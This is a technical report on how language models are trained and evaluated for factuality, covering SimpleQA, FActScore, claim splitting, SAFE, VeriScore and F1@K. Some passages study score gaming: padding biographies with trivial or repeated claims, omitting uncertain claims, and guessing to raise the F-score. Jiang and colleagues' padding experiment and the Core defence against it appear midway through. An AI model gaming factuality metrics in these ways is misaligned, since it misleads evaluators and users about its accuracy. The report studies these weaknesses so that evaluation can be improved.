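# Training language models for factuality: short answers versus long-form text

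## Two kinds of factual answer and how models are trained on them

A language model writes text by predicting one fragment at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and these errors, called hallucinations, tend to read as smoothly as the true statements. Developers can train a model to make fewer of them, and they often measure the improvement on short questions with one checkable answer because these are easy to grade. But people also ask models for explanations and biographies that run to several paragraphs, and a model that improves on short questions may not improve on these longer answers.

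In short-form question answering, a model gives one brief, checkable answer to a question such as "When was Einstein born?" In long-form generation, it writes one or more paragraphs containing many factual claims, such as an account of Einstein's life. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) point out in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* that a model can answer the question about Einstein's birth correctly and still fail to give the same date when it writes about his life.

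When a user asks a short question, such as a person's birth date, the model either gives a date or declines to answer (abstention), and anyone can see which it did. When the user asks for a biography, the model chooses most of the facts itself. It may make ten claims or sixty, and it can leave out the birth date without the reader noticing. A model can therefore make a biography more accurate by writing less and keeping to the claims it is most likely to get right, an option it doesn't have with a short question. This is why a long answer needs at least two measurements: factual precision, which is the share of its claims that evidence supports, and the supported-claim count, which is the number of those claims. "Hallucination rate" means the share of questions answered wrongly in short-form tests, but the share of claims that are false or unsupported in long-form tests.

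### Grading a short answer

The older way of grading compares strings of text. For *TriviaQA* (2017), Joshi, Choi and colleagues gathered about 95,000 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. They designed it as a reading test, with documents in which a system could look for the answer, but it later became an early standard for testing what a model can recall unaided. Scores measured exact match or word overlap with the reference answer, and if that answer was the title of a Wikipedia article, its listed aliases also counted. This method is easy to automate but crude. When Joshi and colleagues checked 100 of their best system's answers that had been marked wrong, 12 were partly right ("Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars") and 3 were valid answers missing from the key. A blank scored zero, the same as a wrong name, so a system gained nothing by declining to answer.

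*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions from OpenAI with a separate grade for declining to answer. Human trainers wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time, and a question stayed in the set only if a second trainer independently gave the same answer. Each question also had to be hard enough that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. After a third trainer re-answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that around 3% of the set was faulty.

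A second language model grades each answer against a reference answer. For example, when the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the grader marks "Wout Weghorst" as correct. It marks "Virgil van Dijk" as incorrect, along with any answer that names both men. It marks "I don't know the answer to that question" as not attempted.

Wei and colleagues combine the three grades into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ unattempted questions, the F-score is $2c/(2c+2i+n)$. They concede that a model can gain by guessing whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, but the threshold is in fact lower. Over a large set of questions, a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds half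 the current F-score, so a model scoring 40% gains from any guess with more than about a 20% chance of being right. Their alternative gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no attempt and $-p$ for a wrong answer, where the tester chooses the penalty $p$. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right exceeds $p/(1+p)$, which is 90% when $p=9$.

Which model ranks first depends on the metric. The table shows three of the 2024 results in percent, and the last column is calculated from the three grades.

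| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | F-score | Score at $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 |

GPT-4o has a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but gives far more wrong answers. Training GPT-4o to abstain more often could sharply reduce its hallucination rate without teaching it any new facts.

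Wei and colleagues do not claim that their findings about short answers apply to paragraphs. They describe their narrow scope as a way to make measurement tractable, and they leave open whether improving a model's behaviour on short questions also improves its long answers, and whether the ability to answer short questions correlates with the ability to write long, fact-filled answers. The second could be true without the first. Larger models might do better at both tasks simply because they know more, while training a given model on short questions might not change its essays.

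### SimpleQA after its correction

SimpleQA quickly became a standard test, but researchers soon found faults in it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reported wrong reference answers, a heavy skew towards dates and names of people, and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000, largely to reduce repetition and imbalance, but also to remove questions whose source websites restrict AI developers' use of their pages. Because cleaning makes a test easier, they favoured questions that three leading models had all answered wrongly. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so average scores barely changed.

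The grader also changed. Many numerical answers now come with an acceptable range, and an answer that lists several candidates without settling on one counts as not attempted. The grader must also ignore everything in a response except the part that answers the question. For example, when asked who governed Assam in early 1949, one model correctly named Sri Prakasa and added the dates he took and left office. Under the revised rule, those dates don't affect the grade. This is sensible for a short-form test, but it means that a model can score perfectly even if the text around its answers is full of errors, and that surrounding text makes up most of a long answer.

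In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the corrected test without tools, with an F-score of 55.6% to GPT-5's 52.3%. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect results when models can use tools such as web search, so the test is useful only for measuring parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up.

Scores from other sources need care for the same reason. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists a top score of 97.1% on the original SimpleQA and an average of 37.8%, but developers reported all 44 scores themselves, and a score alone doesn't show whether the model could search. Epoch AI, a research group, uses its own runs for its *SimpleQA Verified* page, but for ease of interpretation it reports only the share of correct answers, which gives no credit for abstention. In the results of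 Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, while GPT-5 attempted 94.6% and answered 50.9% correctly. By subtraction, Claude Opus 4 answered about 16% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 44%, a difference that the share of correct answers doesn't show.

Newer tests use the same format. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of questions that reflect what many users want to know, each with an answer that Wikipedia supports.

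### Errors about the world and errors about a document

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divides hallucinations into two kinds. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified, while faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions or supplied text, or contradict the rest of the answer. A model makes a factuality error if it credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, or claims that the Eiffel Tower's construction wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal of which there is no evidence. It makes a faithfulness error if a user supplies a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model's summary puts it in the region's mountain ranges. The summary would still be unfaithful if the passage were mistaken.

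The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some researchers treat the supplied source as the standard of fact, which makes faithfulness to the source and factuality the same thing. The distinction matters when comparing training results, because a model can learn to copy a document reliably without recalling facts any better unaided. This report is mainly about errors about the world.

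### Three ways to train

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training, when it learns to continue very large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes next, developers pair prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the target. Training for factuality requires true targets. For a question about Einstein's birthday, the target is the date. For open-ended prompts, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, had a model write ten answers to each and kept the one with the highest factual precision. Supervised fine-tuning uses only good examples and does not single out particular wrong answers to make them less likely.

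Preference tuning adds the bad example. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It takes a fixed set of answer pairs and adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over them. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

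Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the other one. The term $P_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. So $h(y)$ is positive when the model in training gives $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number $z$ into one between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the reference. At the start the two models give the same probabilities, so $h$ is 0 for both answers and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other one, and the pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order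 have the most effect on the weight updates. If the prompt asks for a birthday, the pair can be a right date and a wrong one. When the answers are biographies, a single preference label applies to each whole text, so training lowers the probability of the true sentences in the rejected biography along with the false ones.

DPO learns from answers that somebody collected beforehand. In online reinforcement learning the model writes new answers as training proceeds, and each receives a numerical reward. The usual method here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each question the model writes a group of answers. Answer number $i$ contributes the quantity

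$$J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

and training maximizes the average of $J_i$ over the answers in each group and over all questions. Here $L_i$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $t$ a position in it. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ divides the probability that the current model gives to the token at that position by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a small constant, which limits how much the model gains from a large change in one step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance between the model and a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The advantage $A_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the group's mean reward, divided by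 the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four biographies of Einstein earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are about $+1.4$, 0, 0 and $-1.4$, so the best becomes more likely, the worst becomes less likely, and the middle two have no effect. If short answers earn 1 when right and 0 when wrong, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong also has no effect. Because of the division by $L_i$, a poor answer of 600 tokens receives a smaller penalty per token than an equally poor one of 100. Chen and colleagues use a variant that doesn't divide by $L_i$ or by the standard deviation.

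*DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer over many attempts at a mathematics problem was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not rise. According to the paper, training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and did not add much underlying ability. The same may not be true of facts, but if it is, factuality training mostly changes which of its stored facts a model states and when it abstains. That change could apply to all of the model's answers, or only to the kind it was trained on.

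Researchers therefore need to test whether training on short questions makes long answers more factual, and whether training on long answers makes short ones more factual. If short-question training does improve long answers, it would save a lot of work, because a grader can check a date with one comparison to a reference but has to find evidence for each claim in a biography. To test either effect convincingly, researchers have to train a model on one format and evaluate it on the other. For long answers, they have to count the correct claims that remain as well as the errors that disappear. For short answers, they have to distinguish newly correct answers from new "I don't know" responses.

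## Breaking a long answer into claims: FActScore

To count the true claims in a long answer, a grader must first decide what counts as one claim, and a sentence is too big. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) found that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A grader who has to pass or fail a mixed sentence will either overlook an error or reject something true. *FActScore* instead scores atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Most later methods for grading long answers also start by splitting the text this way.

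### From a biography to a score

The test asks a model to "Tell me a bio of" a named person. A second language model splits each sentence of the answer into atomic claims. For each claim, a search system retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a further model, the verifier, reads them and decides whether the claim is true or false. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the verifier accepts, which is its factual precision. A model's FActScore is the average over its answers:

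$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C],\qquad \mathrm{FActScore}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[f(M_x)\mid M_x\text{ responds}\big]$$

Here $A_y$ is the list of claims in answer $y$, $C$ is the source of evidence, $X$ is the set of prompts and $M_x$ is model $M$'s answer to prompt $x$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise. The score measures support in a chosen source, so a true claim that is missing from Wikipedia counts as an error.

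The condition "$M_x$ responds" excludes abstentions from the average, so a model can raise its score by declining to write about people it would describe less accurately. In human evaluation, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. Counting every abstention as zero gives scores of 50.0% and 42.3%, which cuts ChatGPT's lead from about 16 points to about 8.

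The published definition ignores length, but the software doesn't. According to PyPI's *FActScore* page, where users download the package, the default settings lower the score of any answer with fewer than ten claims, or roughly two sentences. The code, of which uithub hosts a copy, multiplies $f(y)$ by

$$p(n)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n>\gamma\\ e^{\,1-\gamma/n} & \text{if } n\le\gamma\end{cases}$$

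where $n$ is the number of claims and $\gamma$ is 10 unless the user changes it. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 turns the penalty off. The software also leaves the detection of abstentions off by default, and PyPI recommends that users write a detector suited to their own model. Without one, the splitter may treat an apology as a biography.

Suppose a model writes: "Albert Einstein was a physicist who was born in Ulm in 1879. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity, moved to the United States in 1933, became a professor at Harvard and died in Boston." These two sentences contain eight claims.

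| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Einstein was a physicist. | Supported |
| 2 | Einstein was born in Ulm. | Supported |
| 3 | Einstein was born in 1879. | Supported |
| 4 | Einstein won the Nobel Prize in Physics. | Supported |
| 5 | Einstein won the prize for his theory of relativity. | Not supported (it was for the photoelectric effect) |
| 6 | Einstein moved to the United States in 1933. | Supported |
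| 7 | Einstein became a professor at Harvard. | Not supported (he joined an institute in Princeton) |
| 8 | Einstein died in Boston. | Not supported (he died in Princeton) |

Five of the eight claims have support, so the precision is 62.5%. Suppose the model has low confidence in claims 5 to 8 and leaves them out. Precision rises to 100% because the four remaining claims are all correct, but the model's knowledge has not improved and the reader has lost a true fact, the move to the United States.

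The penalty reverses this result. It multiplies the eight-claim version's score by about 0.78, giving 48.7%, and the four-claim version's by about 0.22, giving 22.3%. Even if the model deleted only the three false claims, its score would fall to 36.8%. Above ten claims, the penalty disappears. A model that writes 40 claims, 24 of them true, can keep only the 11 to which it assigns the highest confidence and raise its score from 60% to 100% if all 11 are correct. The penalty therefore discourages one-line answers but does not stop a model from omitting many claims it could get right. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

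### The human study and the automatic estimate

Min and colleagues first had people split biographies into claims and check them. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, sampling evenly across five levels of prominence and four groups of world regions, and collected biographies of them from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI, which combines a language model with a search engine. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, splitting claims in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt, and irrelevant claims counted against the score. The work cost $4 per biography. Two freelancers labelled the same biographies for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity AI.

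Perplexity AI scored only 71.5%, even though it could have copied the right Wikipedia page. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. For all three systems, claims near the end of a biography were wrong more often than claims near the start. Min and colleagues suggest this is likely because models tend to begin with facts that appear often in their training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early mistakes lead to later ones. A short answer has no earlier text in which a model could make such mistakes, and Min and colleagues infer that short answers alone may not adequately test factual precision.

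Automatic scoring is far cheaper, at about $1 per 100 sentences according to its PyPI page, or 5 cents for a five-sentence biography. Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but this is the gap between the estimated and human average scores for a whole system, using whichever verifier came closest for that system. Neither of the two verifiers they recommend stayed within 2 points on all three systems tested. ChatGPT with retrieved passages missed the human averages for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity AI by 5.1, 6.8 and 0.8 points. A small Llama model, combined with a check on how probable the retrieved passages make the words of the claim, missed by 1.4, 0.4 and 9.9 points. Someone testing a new model can't know in advance which verifier will come closest to human scores.

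A verifier can also estimate the average score accurately while misjudging many individual claims. The ChatGPT verifier was better than the Llama one at identifying unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies (an F1 score of 80.2 against 70.5), but its average was further off because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. The Llama verifier made more mistakes, but they largely cancelled out. In a sample of 30 errors by the ChatGPT verifier, 70% arose because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. To establish that an actor did not appear in a film, for example, a checker may have to read the whole page. Such errors matter more if developers use the score as a training signal, because training rewards or punishes individual answers.

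Min and colleagues then ran the automatic version on biographies of 500 other people. The table gives some of the results from the ChatGPT verifier. The last column is the product of the two before it, so it is approximate.

| Model | Prompts answered | Claims per answer | FActScore | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.2% | 60.8 | 73.1% | 44 |
| ChatGPT | 84.2% | 37.0 | 71.6% | 26 |
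| Alpaca 65B | 100% | 17.1 | 55.6% | 10 |
| Vicuna 13B | 76.6% | 50.9 | 46.6% | 24 |

GPT-4 and ChatGPT have nearly the same precision, but GPT-4 states far more correct facts. Alpaca's precision is nine points higher than Vicuna's, but it states fewer than half as many correct facts. The scores also depend on the verifier. The Llama verifier gives lower scores to both GPT-4 (59.9%) and ChatGPT (60.4%) and reverses their order, although the two verifiers' scores correlate at 0.99 across all the models.

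### Finer and coarser splits

The definition of an atomic claim doesn't specify how small a claim must be. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. One split gives two claims, that he was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Both are false, so the sentence scores 0%. A finer split gives four claims, two of them true, so the sentence scores 50%.

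Wanner and colleagues applied six splitting methods to the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected from 12 models, and found that the same texts received different FActScores depending on the method. They compared the methods using DecompScore, the number of claims per biography that the original sentences actually contained. It ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, with FActScore's own splitter at around 32. The method they proposed scored highest. It uses a prompt with handmade examples inspired by Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, and each claim in these examples states one property of one thing or one relation between two things.

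A splitter could also raise this count by repeating itself, so more claims are not always better. A finer split doesn't always change precision either. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, scored ordinary biographies from the model Mistral 7B at 54.0% with FActScore's prompt and 53.9% with the Russell-inspired one. The number of claims depends more on the splitter, and one splitter can find twice as many as another in the same text. Researchers who compare supported-claim counts before and after training therefore need to use the same splitter both times.

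Splitters can also change a text's meaning. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that the resulting claims may all be factual and still misrepresent the original, and proposes scoring each split for completeness and correctness, among other properties.

### Claims that lose their context

A claim that is clear in its paragraph can become ambiguous on its own. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson which states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is checked without the rest of the biography, a page about another Ann Jansson can support it, and the verifier accepts it.

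Putting the missing context back helps, but too much context makes a claim harder to verify. If the rewritten claim also gives Jansson's date of birth and club, a source must support those details as well as the medal. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular" facts, which add just enough context to identify the subject. They first prompt GPT-4 to determine, from its own knowledge, whether several people or things share the name and, if so, which detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or birth year. A second prompt then adds that detail to the claim.

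To measure the harm from adding too much, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and rewrote them with two existing prompts. They looked for rewritten claims that contained more than one fact, and generated articles that supported the original claim but left out the extra fact. For example, an article might confirm that a Blackpink album came out in 2018 without calling it a compilation, while the rewritten claim included both facts. With the more careful prompt, 3.9% of all claims switched from supported to unsupported, and after reading these cases, Gunjal and Durrett judged that the rewriting had added too much in 44% of them. With the looser prompt, 13.4% of claims switched, and they judged that the rewriting had added too much in 73% of those. Averaged over the two prompts, rewriting caused this error in about 6% of all claims. If such errors fall independently, around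 60% of answers with 15 claims would contain at least one.

Later work has not removed the tension. *TriQua* (2026) compared several splitters on biographies and on LongFact, a set of broader prompts. The claims produced by the splitter from VeriScore, a later scoring method, stood alone best but followed less reliably from the source text. On inspection, the splitter sometimes added details the text did not contain.

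### Padding with the obvious

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a model can raise its precision by adding true but useless claims. Jiang and colleagues note that a biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human would score 100%. To test how much this could raise a model's score, they wrote sample biographies in two styles, one full of trivial statements and one that repeated easy facts. They had Mistral 7B generate more biographies in each style, then fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the generated text.

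| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on trivial claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trained on trivial claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

After this training, GPT-2 outscored ordinary Mistral by 28 points, although its output contained nothing useful. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then appended filler. With enough filler, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

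Their repair, Core, sits between the splitter and the verifier and decides which claims deserve checking. Let $x_i$ be 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it drops it. Core then chooses the claims that

$$\text{maximize}\ \sum_i w_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ or claim } j \text{ implies the other}$$

A further condition requires that at least a set share of the kept claims follow from the sentences they came from. The constraint in the formula removes repetition, because of two claims that say the same thing only one can stay. The weights deal with triviality. Core starts from a list $H$ of statements that are almost certain to hold for anyone with a biography, such as "X is a person" and "X exists", and sets

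$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\big[-\log P(c_i\mid h)\big]$$

where $P(c_i\mid h)$ is a model's estimate of the probability of claim $c_i$ given statement $h$. A claim that is nearly certain for any person has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, while a specific date has a large weight. Core also leaves out claims that follow directly from the list. It can even catch a model that covers every possibility. If a text claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, FActScore can give half credit, but Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, and gives none.

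With Core, the padded texts all scored below the ordinary ones, as they also did in tests on geography, culture and medicine. Repetition seems to matter much less when nobody is trying to exploit the score. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core to claims from several splitting methods, and nearly all the FActScores changed by no more than two percent. Jiang and colleagues concede that Core can't stop every trick and depends on the models that judge implication. It also evaluates only what a model has written, so the shortened Einstein biography, with its four true claims, would still score 100%.

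### True claims that mislead together

A text can mislead even if every claim in it passes verification. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one of them a swimmer. Each claim is true of one of the men, but a reader would conclude that the swimmer died in 1970, which is false. A verifier that checks each claim separately, against evidence about both men, would pass them all.

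FActScore's test largely avoids this problem because Min and colleagues used people whose names lead to a single Wikipedia page and searched only that page. For ambiguous names, Gunjal and Durrett's molecular facts partly solve the problem by adding identifying details to the claim. If the claim is "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", evidence about the other Dick Hanley no longer supports it.

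Omissions can also mislead. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that calls her queen and explains that she was excluded from the line of succession. Every claim in it is supported, but it never mentions how she got back into the line of succession, so readers can't tell how she became queen. Detecting such omissions requires a measure of coverage, the share of the relevant information that an answer includes, which Min and colleagues left for later work.

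### Why biographies are an easy case

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind FActScore: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, all claims matter equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions. Even so, about 70% of their annotators' disagreements concerned claims open to interpretation, such as that Chadwick Boseman, an actor who produced one music video, "was a producer".

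Many other long answers fit the assumptions less well than biographies do. An explanation of why a war began includes causal claims on which historians differ. In medical advice, a wrong dose matters more than a wrong date for the drug's approval, but both errors count equally in the score. The evidence is also unusually good for biographies, since every person in the sample has a Wikipedia page, but it still has gaps. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and found that three were true, including the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. The default copy of Wikipedia dates from April 2023, so it can't support claims about later events.

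FActScore's automatic scoring seems less reliable outside biographies. Min and colleagues tried it on ten ChatGPT summaries of research papers, and the automatic score was 73.6% against a human score of 66.2%. The sample is small, but that 7.4-point gap is well above the 2% error they report for biographies. *MedScore* (2025) scored free-form medical answers and found that the choice of verification method changed the results greatly. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer object that FActScore assumes every claim can be verified, which makes it unsuitable for most kinds of long answer. Advice and opinions can't be checked against Wikipedia, so if the splitter turns them into claims, the verifier has no way to judge them.

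## Checking claims by web search: LongFact, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia. This works for people who have a page there, but many long answers cover topics that no encyclopedia page does. Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used web search instead in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They released a set of prompts called LongFact and an automatic checker called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). They also proposed a score, F1@K, that rewards both accuracy and the amount of correct content.

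LongFact contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, according to the news site DailyAI. The DeepMind team chose the topics and had GPT-4 write the prompts. Half are about concepts within a topic, and half are about objects such as people, organisations or events, as in "Can you provide an overview of the International Monetary Fund?" A good answer needs several paragraphs. Chen and colleagues, among others, test models on 250 of the object prompts, so a published LongFact score may not cover concepts.

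### How SAFE checks an answer

Suppose a model's answer about the International Monetary Fund includes the sentence "It has its headquarters in Washington and lends to governments." SAFE, which originally ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, would check it in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into claims: "It has its headquarters in Washington" and "It lends to governments".
2. Make each claim self-contained by replacing "It" with "The International Monetary Fund".
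3. Test whether the claim is relevant enough to the question to be worth checking, and drop it if not.
4. Send queries about the claim to Google Search and read the results.
5. Decide whether the results support the claim.

The DeepMind team tested SAFE on about 16,000 claims that people had already labelled. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with the human annotators 72% of the time. It also cost about a twentieth as much as human checking. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the DeepMind team found SAFE right in 76, the annotators right in 19 and neither right in the rest. If the sample was typical, only the annotators were right on about 5% of all the claims, and only SAFE was right on about 21%. These figures exclude any claims that both misjudged.

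These claims all came from the biographies that Min and colleagues had collected for FActScore, so Song and colleagues question whether SAFE's results generalize to other subjects. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the annotators, who had to decide whether Wikipedia supported a claim, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true claim was missing from Wikipedia, an annotator who followed the instructions could still be judged wrong when SAFE disagreed.

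The DeepMind paper called SAFE's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of inflated claims, replied that the word might only mean better than "an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling 1985 chess software superhuman. VentureBeat agreed that a real test would compare SAFE with expert fact-checkers. The results suggest that SAFE can replace hired annotators for biographies at much lower cost, but they don't establish how accurate it is on the 38 topics in LongFact.

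### F1@K and the value of a longer answer

FActScore's software penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims and ignores length above that. F1@K instead combines precision with a form of recall based on the supported-claim count. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

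and the score is 0 if $S=0$. The tester chooses $K$, the number of supported claims at which an answer earns full recall. The table compares a short answer whose claims are all correct with a long answer that is 70% correct.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@32 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 47.6% | 18.2% |
| Long | 50 | 35 | 70% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 46.7% |

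The short answer wins only if $K$ is 14 or less. With a larger $K$, the long answer wins despite its 15 unsupported claims.

F1@K also affects which claims are worth adding. While an answer has no more than $K$ supported claims, the formula simplifies to $2S/(T+K)$. One more claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported exceeds half the current score, the same rule that applies to guessing under SimpleQA's F-score. At $K=32$, the short answer in the table gains from any extra claim with more than about a 24% chance of support. F1@K can therefore reward a model for including claims that are probably false, whereas FActScore rewards it for omitting its less certain claims. Once an answer has $K$ supported claims, recall can't rise further, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be supported than the average claim already in the answer.

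### VeriScore checks only what can be checked

VeriScore, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the web search and the F1@K formula but changes how claims are extracted. SAFE follows FActScore in turning every part of a text into claims. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's claims included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number", and that it turned a remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

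VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time, place and identity that a reader would need to look it up. The extractor ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It processes the answer one sentence at a time. In the original version, its input also includes up to three sentences before and one after, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. This removes the need for SAFE's separate rewriting step. Song and colleagues also dropped SAFE's relevance test because they found it discarded claims worth checking. VeriScore extracted an average of 2.24 claims per sentence from GPT-4's answers to LongFact prompts and 0.03 from its short stories.

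Three annotators compared the claim lists that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. But Song and colleagues had asked them to pick the list with the least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. To save time and money, Song and colleagues had also left out SAFE's relevance test, which might have removed some of the claims the annotators disliked. The result shows that VeriScore's extractor works as intended, but not that its final scores are more accurate than SAFE's.

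To verify a claim, VeriScore searches Google using the whole claim as the query and gives a model up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short snippet. The model labels the claim as supported or unsupported. It uses "unsupported" both when the results contradict the claim and when they are inconclusive.

### What K stands for

In VeriScore, $K$ is the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested, calculated separately for each kind of prompt. For the 16 models that Song and colleagues tested, it was 32 on LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for ShareGPT, a set of everyday chatbot requests. GPT-4o scored 86.7% on LongFact but 56.7% on biographies. It had the best average over six kinds of prompt, but on ShareGPT it scored 51.5%, while a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters scored 54.8%. A model's score on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't reliably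 predict its rank on another.

One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5%, while another wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0%. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the shorter answers. They also call it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred, since later claims in a long answer tend to be less accurate.

Chen and colleagues object that $K$, used this way, is a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many claims an answer should contain, and that it can produce a recall above 1. Recall can exceed 1 only if a tester divides $S$ by $K$ without a cap, and both the published VeriScore formula and the version in *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) have one. The first objection applies even with a cap, because a median over models measures how much those models happen to write, including their false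 claims, and readers may need more or less than that. Chen and colleagues report the supported-claim count directly.

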